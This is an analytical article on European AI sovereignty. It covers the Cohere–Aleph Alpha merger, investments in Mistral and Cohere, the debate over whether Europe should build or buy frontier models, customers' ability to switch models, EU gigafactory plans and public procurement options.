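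Schwarz Group owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. It also runs a cloud business, STACKIT, which sells European customers an alternative to Amazon and Microsoft. Cohere needs somewhere to run its models, and those models could attract customers to STACKIT, so Schwarz's investment in Cohere could pay off even if Cohere's shares never rise.

Schwarz was also an early backer of Aleph Alpha, which Cohere has agreed to merge with. Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and for a few years German politicians treated it as the country's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced that it had secured more than $500 million. German newspapers later worked out that investors had paid only a little over €100 million for shares. Most of the rest was research funding and promised orders. In 2024 the company gave up competing to build the best general-purpose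 models and concentrated on software that helps governments and companies use them. Andrulis said that having a European language model was no longer enough to make a business.

Aleph Alpha still has things that Cohere lacks, especially experience with German public bodies. It supplied the technology for F13, a text assistant for civil servants in the state of Baden-Württemberg. Cohere brings much more money, along with models that it continues to develop. The merged company plans headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, which would let it present itself to German ministries as partly German.

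SAP, Mistral's main ally in Germany, bought stakes in Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Anthropic in 2023, so it has also invested in Mistral's new German rival.

At the end of October the companies had only agreed to merge, although 环球网 had described the merger as complete in the middle of that month. German law lets the federal government review and, if necessary, block the purchase of a German company by a buyer from outside the EU. The government can therefore set conditions before the deal closes, when the buyer most wants its approval.

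The government has also obtained a say in Cohere itself. On 26 November the German news agency dpa reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (2026) that the government was buying a stake with special rights for a symbolic one euro, and that this may be only a first step. Governments typically use such a stake, often called a golden share, to veto a short list of decisions, such as selling the company, moving its headquarters or transferring important technology abroad.

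A golden share is cheap protection, but it only lets a government block decisions. Germany could perhaps use one to prevent Cohere from closing the Berlin office or selling itself to an American company, but not to make Cohere train a competitive model, publish the weights or keep an old version running for a German hospital. For those, Germany would need a contract as a customer, which would cost more than a golden share.

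### Does it matter who owns the company?

Foreign shareholders are less of a threat to sovereignty than they may seem. The investors in Mistral's September round together bought about 14% of the company if its valuation includes the new €3 billion, and about 12% if it doesn't. Samsung's share of that, plus the small stake it has held since 2024, is far too small to give it control of Mistral. By the same calculation, new investors would get 16% to 20% of Cohere if it reaches its target.

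A minority shareholder also doesn't make a company subject to the laws of the shareholder's country. An American venture fund that owns a few percent of Mistral has no access to customers' data, so it can't hand that data over to an American court. A company's own operations abroad expose it to foreign law much more. Mistral has an office in California and American customers, so American courts would have some power over it even if all its shareholders were French.

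The owners matter more for the future because training the next Mistral Large will cost a great deal, and whoever pays for it can influence whether Mistral publishes the weights, which countries it serves first and whether it stays independent. Investors usually want to sell their shares eventually, either on the stock market or to a bigger company. The most likely buyers at €21 billion or more are American, and a sale to one of them would change Mistral far more than Samsung's investment did.

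The European Commission's framework for rating cloud services has a strategic category that covers whether the bodies with decisive authority over a provider are in the EU, how well the provider is protected against a change of control, and how much of its financing comes from European sources. Mistral does well on the first criterion but is mixed on the third, because its financing comes from Korean, American and European sources. Cohere has more German money than Mistral, but decisive authority over it will be at least partly in Toronto.

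How much a supplier's ownership matters to a customer depends on what the customer has bought. A Dutch bank that runs a downloaded copy of Large 4 can ignore who the shareholders are. A ministry that uses a hosted service should ask its supplier for a contract that survives a takeover. If it buys from Cohere, it also depends on a foreign country. Canada is friendly and has little reason to cut Germany off, but many Europeans thought the same of the United States a few years ago.

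Nvidia has invested in both Mistral and Cohere, and both need its chips, so some of the money it invests will come back as orders. That makes the investments weak evidence of what customers want. Nvidia benefits when more companies and countries decide they need their own AI. Samsung, whose memory chips go into AI servers, and ASML, which supplies the chip factories, also benefit to a lesser extent. Suppliers like these can gain from a boom in sovereign AI even if no sovereign AI company ever makes a profit.

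### Customers, governments and hopeful investors

State policy explains a large part of Cohere's round. Canada's contribution could reach a little over a fifth of the target. Ottawa has clear reasons to contribute, since Cohere is Canada's best-known AI company and Canada has its own reasons to worry about depending on the United States. Public money appears to play a smaller part in Mistral's round, judging by the lead investor. But an EU-backed fund is taking part, which shows private investors that European governments want the company to survive and lowers the investors' risk.

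Governments have been more willing to invest than to buy. Investing is easier, since a minister can announce it quickly, while a purchase needs a tender, a working product and officials who want to use it. But purchases would do more for the companies, because an investor provides money once and the company still has to find customers. A public office that uses Large 4 every day finds its faults, pays again next year and gives other offices a reason to try it.

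European politicians also seem less sure than before that the models have to be European. According to Politico, as retold by 环球网, politicians and technology executives have recently shifted their focus from building frontier models to using whatever models work, and both the European Commission and the Council want to emphasise adoption. If that view prevails, more public money will go to projects like the German platform and less to companies that train models.

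The valuations rest mostly on expectations. Mistral's valuation of more than €21 billion is about 21 times the revenue that Mensch forecast for 2026. That is expensive for an ordinary software company but not absurd for one whose revenue grew about twentyfold in a year. Cohere looks much more expensive. Its new valuation is roughly 100 times the annualised revenue of about $240 million that it reported to investors for the end of 2025. Even if revenue has tripled since then, the ratio would be above 30. Aleph Alpha's business adds some revenue, but probably not enough to change the comparison.

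Investors who accept these prices are betting that fear of American shutdowns and distrust of Chinese models will turn into contracts over the next few years. They could be right even if most customers don't care about sovereignty, because a bank may sign with Mistral just to have a second supplier. But the bet would weaken for both companies if Washington promised Europe reliable access to its best models and kept the promise for a few years, because many of the customers who now ask SAP where its models come from would probably stop asking. The contracts already signed would then be a better guide to demand than the funding rounds, starting with CMA CGM's five-year contract with Mistral, which ends in 2030.

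## Should Europe build its own leading models or buy them?

On 15 October 2026, nine days after the preview of Large 4, Arthur Mensch published an essay on LinkedIn titled "Build or surrender". He called the idea of leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that Mensch added on 20 October that if Europe only built applications, it would get "leftovers" and a "big trade balance problem". Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, took the same side.

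Mensch was answering a view that had become popular in Brussels. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift. A year earlier, she had called a European AI "crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*.

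Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, went further than von der Leyen. He thinks Europe should put no effort into a frontier lab. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking* that Junestrand sees models as an input and applications as Europe's chance to lead the world.

Von der Leyen never proposed that Europe stop building models. In June her Commission had chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. Mensch's objection to giving up therefore applies to Junestrand's position rather than hers.

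KIberblick goes through Mensch's essay point by point. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Europe built applications for the internet and left the platforms to American companies, which European firms now pay more than €260 billion a year for cloud services and software.
2. Nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, but a closed model has an owner who can raise the price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version.
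3. Foreign open models are only a partial answer, because their makers decide what to publish next, when, and under which licence.
4. A state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it relies on, and to count on having them tomorrow.
5. So Europe has to build frontier models itself.

Junestrand argues that Europe can't realistically build a competitive lab, that it can buy good models from others, and that most of the value lies in what companies do with them.

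Both men have money at stake. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold in a year and wants more capital to do it, while Legora runs entirely on models it buys from American labs. But Stanciuc points out that a European lab would supply Legora, not compete with it, so Junestrand would gain from a good one, although he doesn't expect it to be good.

### Who earns the money from AI?

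European companies get software and computing in return for the €260 billion they pay. Making the same things in Europe would cost money too, and some of it would still go abroad. Mistral's $830 million loan for its data centre near Paris comes to about $200 million a year over four years, just under a fifth of the revenue Mensch forecast for 2026. Much of the loan presumably goes to Nvidia.

Software companies now spend some of the money that used to go to engineers' salaries on AI models, and Kutylowski worries that without European models this money flows to the United States. But whether a model has competitors matters much more than its nationality. Suppose a German firm replaces €100,000 worth of programming with €10,000 worth of American AI. The €10,000 leaves Europe, but the firm still has €90,000 to keep, invest or pass on to its customers. If the only adequate model cost €80,000,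 its American owner would get most of the gain.

A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？* ("Build, or surrender?", 2026), treats the choice between building and buying as a bet on whether models become a commodity, like rice. When products in one layer of an industry become interchangeable, profits tend to move to the layer next to it. For example, assembling PCs became a poor business while the makers of chips and operating systems got rich. The commentary predicts that AI will split into a cheap layer for emails, customer service and contracts, and a strategic layer for cyber defence, science and the military that is subject to export licences and lists of friendly countries.

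That seems roughly right. For ordinary work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already costs less than a third as much per task as Large 4, but the American restrictions in June affected the newest and strongest models.

Investors don't seem to think the best models will become a commodity. Legora, which builds applications on such models, has just raised another $550 million after talks at a valuation of about $8.5 billion (Junestrand, 2026, *We just raised another $550 million*). Mistral is valued at well over twice that, and the leading American labs at hundreds of billions. Investors may be wrong, but they are betting that the best models will earn far more than the applications built on them.

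Even one of Legora's investors, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, wants Europe to own more than applications. She argues that services make up 70% of Europe's GDP, that AI is starting to replace some of that work, and that the value will leave unless Europe has its own energy and computing. *Legora's Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Junestrand, who was on stage with her in Turin, agreed that sovereignty matters for energy, defence and infrastructure. He called sovereignty "kind of an excuse" only in software, where customers have offices all over the world.

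### How easily can a customer switch?

If customers can switch models cheaply, no model's owner can charge much or impose harsh terms. The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks European industry is about to lose the ability to switch. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), she attacks the writer Anton Leicht's proposal that America build the models, Europe supply industrial data and expertise, and the two share the profits.

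Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that the profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having other options. She argues that a factory has no other options once it has tied one company's model into all its systems and runs on that company's infrastructure. A contract can't fix this, because circumstances change and the stronger party gets to renegotiate.

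Switching models is easier for some customers than for others. The search engine Ecosia halved its costs by replacing Mistral's models with Chinese open ones on European servers, according to Huxiu. A search engine mostly sends text to a model and gets text back. A carmaker whose agents order parts and adjust machines has to test all of those tasks again with a new model, and Large 4's coding results suggest that a model's performance can change a lot when it uses unfamiliar tools.

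KIberblick recommends that firms prepare by putting a layer of their own software between the model and everything else, writing prompts and tests that work with several models, and naming a substitute they could run themselves if necessary. It also argues that a Mistral model from Paris is as foreign to a company in Cologne as a model from San Francisco, although it comes under a more convenient legal system. A firm that can leave its supplier within a week is therefore better off than one that is stuck with a European supplier.

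Preparing to switch only helps if there is an alternative. Alibaba's Joe Tsai told the same Turin event that open source was Europe's only way to AI independence. Mensch responds to such advice that dependence on others, "even on their openness, is still dependence". Alibaba, for example, kept its own largest Qwen model closed.

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published on 11 June, proposes a different way to keep buying safely. Europe would make it easier for American companies to build data centres there in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. This doesn't work if the guarantee comes from the companies. The day after the scenario was published, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and wasn't allowed to. Only the US government could make such a promise, and a later government could break it.

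### Does Europe need the newest models?

Most European companies don't use AI, which is a more basic problem than using an older model. In 2025, only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used it, according to Eurostat figures cited by Huxiu. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Among large companies it was 55%, compared with about 19% among small and medium-sized ones. A Romanian manufacturer that has never used AI would gain far more from adopting any decent model than from upgrading later to a slightly better one. This is the best argument for von der Leyen's position.

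In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should aim for the most useful models instead of the most powerful. He also argues that Europe needn't fear falling behind, because no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the world order. That is hard to accept after the June shutdown, when Washington cut off every foreign user of two models for two weeks or more without bringing down the world order. A government that can do this with little harm to itself can also threaten to do it during a trade dispute.

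Companies at the leading edge do care about delays in getting new models. Stanciuc reports that over the past year, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly given American customers their newest models first. When Politico asked Junestrand whether this was a competitive disadvantage, he said that of course it was.

His answer is a damaging admission for someone who wants Europe to rely on bought models, but it doesn't help Mistral much either. If a delay of a few weeks hurts Legora, using a model that trails the leaders by four months or more would hurt it more. A European model helps a company like Legora only if the wait for the American one is longer than the European model's lag, or if the American one never becomes available. GPT-5.6 was released to everyone 13 days after its preview, so waiting was clearly better in that case.

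Another argument for building models is that the work develops expertise Europe can use elsewhere. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needn't win the race to build ever larger models, but needs enough technical depth to keep its lead in applications. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, wrote under Mensch's essay that frontier labs train young researchers, who later start companies, and that robots need the same infrastructure and insights as language models.

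Mistral's history supports Sitzmann, but it also shows that American companies can train European founders. One of Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind's Paris office and the other two from Meta's Paris lab. Huxiu answers that head office decides what a branch works on and can close it. It adds that papers often leave out the most valuable knowledge, such as how to rescue a failing training run.

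### Would more money close the gap?

OpenAI used about 26 times as many GPUs for GPT-6 Astra as Mistral used for Large 4. If Mistral used six times as many for its next model and OpenAI used three times as many, the ratio would fall to 13, but it would stay at 26 if OpenAI also used six times as many.

A well-run lab can get fairly close to the frontier without matching the leaders' spending. Chinese developers have had trouble getting the best chips, yet Moonshot's best open model was only about three months behind the leading closed models in early December. Large 4 was also a big step up from Mistral's earlier models. But no European or Chinese lab has overtaken the leaders this way.

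Europe also divides its AI resources among national projects. In an interview for *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026), Piotr Sankowski, who signed an open letter on European AI, blames national silos. Dividing a budget is especially harmful in training because 35 small models cannot be combined into a large one. If 35 countries or institutes equally shared the computing used to train Large 4, each would get about 110 of its GPUs for two months. Some national models are meant to serve a small language rather than compete, but they still use scarce engineers and chips.

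Joint projects have their own problems. Europe tried to organise a sovereign cloud by committee with Gaia-X, which most people think fell far short of its goals. The Domyn consortium could do better because it has one clear product to deliver. If its model comes with a true open-source licence, any European cloud company could sell access to it without asking permission, which is not the case with Large 4. The consortium would also give Europe a second source of large models.

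### Matching the frontier, keeping a fallback, or bargaining

Europe has many choices besides building its own leading models or giving up on AI sovereignty. A government could want European models for at least three reasons, which require very different amounts of money.

| Aim | What it takes | Could Large 4 serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best closed models | A fleet of 100,000 or more GPUs in one lab's hands, renewed and enlarged every few years | No |
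| Keep a usable fallback | A decent open model every year or so, and enough machines and staff to run it | Yes, for most office work and a lot of programming |
| Gain bargaining power | A fallback that customers have tested and could move to quickly, in large numbers | Partly |

Europe could technically afford to match the frontier. At roughly $60,000 per GPU, the amount Mistral borrowed for its Paris data centre, 100,000 GPUs would cost $6 billion. But Europe would have to give all of them to one company and then buy a larger fleet soon afterwards, because the leading labs will keep expanding. Few governments would pay for a lab in another country on those terms. Junestrand is probably right that Europe won't match the frontier, though politics is as much the reason as money.

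A fallback is much cheaper. Two months on 3,800 GPUs is about 5.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $88 million to rent even at a high price of $16 an hour. If failed experiments and other preparation cost four times as much again, and 300 scientists cost $400,000 each for a year, the total would be around $560 million, about half of Mistral's forecast revenue for 2026. The cost would rise as leading models advanced. A final run six times as large would cost over $500 million by itself at the same hourly price.

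So Mistral may be able to keep providing Europe with a fallback, funded mostly by its own sales, if enough customers buy. It can do this without having the best models, but it has to keep publishing weights, and customers have to keep machines ready to run them.

Huxiu compares Mistral's value in bargaining to that of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In the 1990s, critics asked why Europe should pay for a second system when GPS was free and worked everywhere, but the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and it alone decided when to stop. Galileo came late, went over budget and failed for several days in 2019, but Europe can now refuse an American offer on navigation. Huxiu argues that Mistral could likewise let Europe refuse American prices for AI, even if its models are never the best.

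The comparison with Galileo is helpful but too favourable to Mistral. Galileo is about as good as GPS, and its satellites work for years. A language model loses value relative to its rivals within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. Chinese open models, which are better and cheaper, already hold prices down for anyone willing to use them. Large 4 adds the most bargaining power where Chinese models are unacceptable, as in defence, or where a country that used them could lose access to American AI.

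The threat to switch also has to be believable. If Washington cut off Europe's banks from American AI, Mistral alone might not have enough GPUs to serve them all. Spare capacity to run models in Europe may matter more than a few extra points on a benchmark, both as a fallback and for bargaining.

Canada has chosen something between building and buying. Dina (2026) reports in *'Frontier fatalism'* that the Canadian government is investing in Cohere, which in return plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing there by 2030. Cohere's founders reject the belief that only a few giant companies can build leading models, which is presumably the fatalism of the title. But Cohere sells secure models to businesses, so its success would be better evidence for building a fallback than for trying to build the leading models.

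### What the EU has planned and what it has spent

The Commission's largest concrete plan is for seven AI gigafactories, huge computing centres for training and running models. It launched the €30 billion programme at the end of July, according to the Chinese site Guancha, citing a Politico report. The other sums in the debate are further from being funded.

| Plan or target | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
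|---|---|---|
| Seven AI gigafactories | About €30 billion | Programme launched, centres still planned |
| Technological sovereignty as a whole | At least €500 billion | A need that von der Leyen stated on 13 November |
| Europe's share of world computing capacity | 15% by 2030 | A proposal from the EU's envoy for industrial AI |
| Computing capacity in the EU | Three times today's | An aim of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act |
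| AI in the EU's 2028–2034 budget | Not settled | Under negotiation |

None of these figures measures actual spending. The €500 billion comes from Xinhua's report on a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin, and the 15% comes from EUbusiness. The gigafactory plan covers 6% of the need von der Leyen stated.

Public money has already paid for some smaller machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 of Nvidia's older GH200 chips. It cost around €500 million, including several years of operation. On paper, it is about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the cluster that trained Large 4. But scientists share it for climate models, physics and other research, so no AI company can take it over for two months.

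The gigafactories could run into the same difficulty. At Mistral's cost per chip, €30 billion would buy about 580,000 GPUs, or 83,000 per site, which is close to the size of the fleet behind GPT-6 Astra. But each site is supposed to serve many European start-ups. If ten companies shared one equally, each would have about twice as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, enough to build a respectable model but far too few to build the best one. The gigafactories suit a policy of fallbacks and applications much better than an attempt to match the frontier.

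The 15% target is much harder than it sounds, because the rest of the world is building too. If Europe has 5% of the world's capacity today and the total grows fivefold by 2030, Europe would need 15 times its present capacity to reach 15%. If it only tripled its capacity, its share would fall to 3%.

*Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), The54's open letter from 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists, compares the "tens of billions" for gigafactories with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing this year. It treats the next EU budget as the real deadline and warns that whatever governments leave out of it won't exist before 2035. Mensch gave a deadline that is harder to check when he told French lawmakers in May that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of AI's value, according to the French Tech Journal's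 *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

In line with von der Leyen's new emphasis on adoption, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised initiatives in November for industrial AI in health, transport, agriculture and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. The initiatives could use European, American or Chinese models.

### Should governments buy European?

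Mistral would benefit from a rule that favoured European suppliers, and it has asked for something close to one. Its policy paper *European AI*, which Mensch presented, calls for faster adoption of AI, especially through public procurement, and for data centres under European control. It calls on governments to become "anchor customers" and on the EU to direct its current IT budgets towards European AI providers.

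The Cloud and AI Development Act is the main proposal so far. It aims to increase demand for sovereign cloud services, as the researcher Margarida Silva told Soares and Jahangir. That might do little for Mistral's models, because a European cloud company can meet this demand by hosting Qwen or GLM. To help European model makers, a rule would have to consider who trained the model.

Such a rule would raise agencies' costs. Large 4 costs $2.06 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.60, so an agency with a million similar tasks a year would pay nearly $1.5 million more for a model with a lower general score. The extra cost may be worth it for a defence ministry, but for a motor vehicle registry it would mostly be a subsidy to Mistral, and giving the company an open grant would be more honest. A general preference for European companies could also conflict with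 the EU's procurement commitments at the World Trade Organization.

Governments could instead pay for what makes a fallback useful. A tender could require the supplier to hand over the weights, support each version for five years and let a second company host the model if the supplier fails. It could also require a yearly test in which the agency moves its work to a substitute. KIberblick argues that a public body which names a product in its tender, or forgets to agree on exit terms, has in effect already decided how sovereign it will be. Mistral could meet these conditions more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't hand over the weights of their leading models, but it would have to compete with any other supplier that could meet them.
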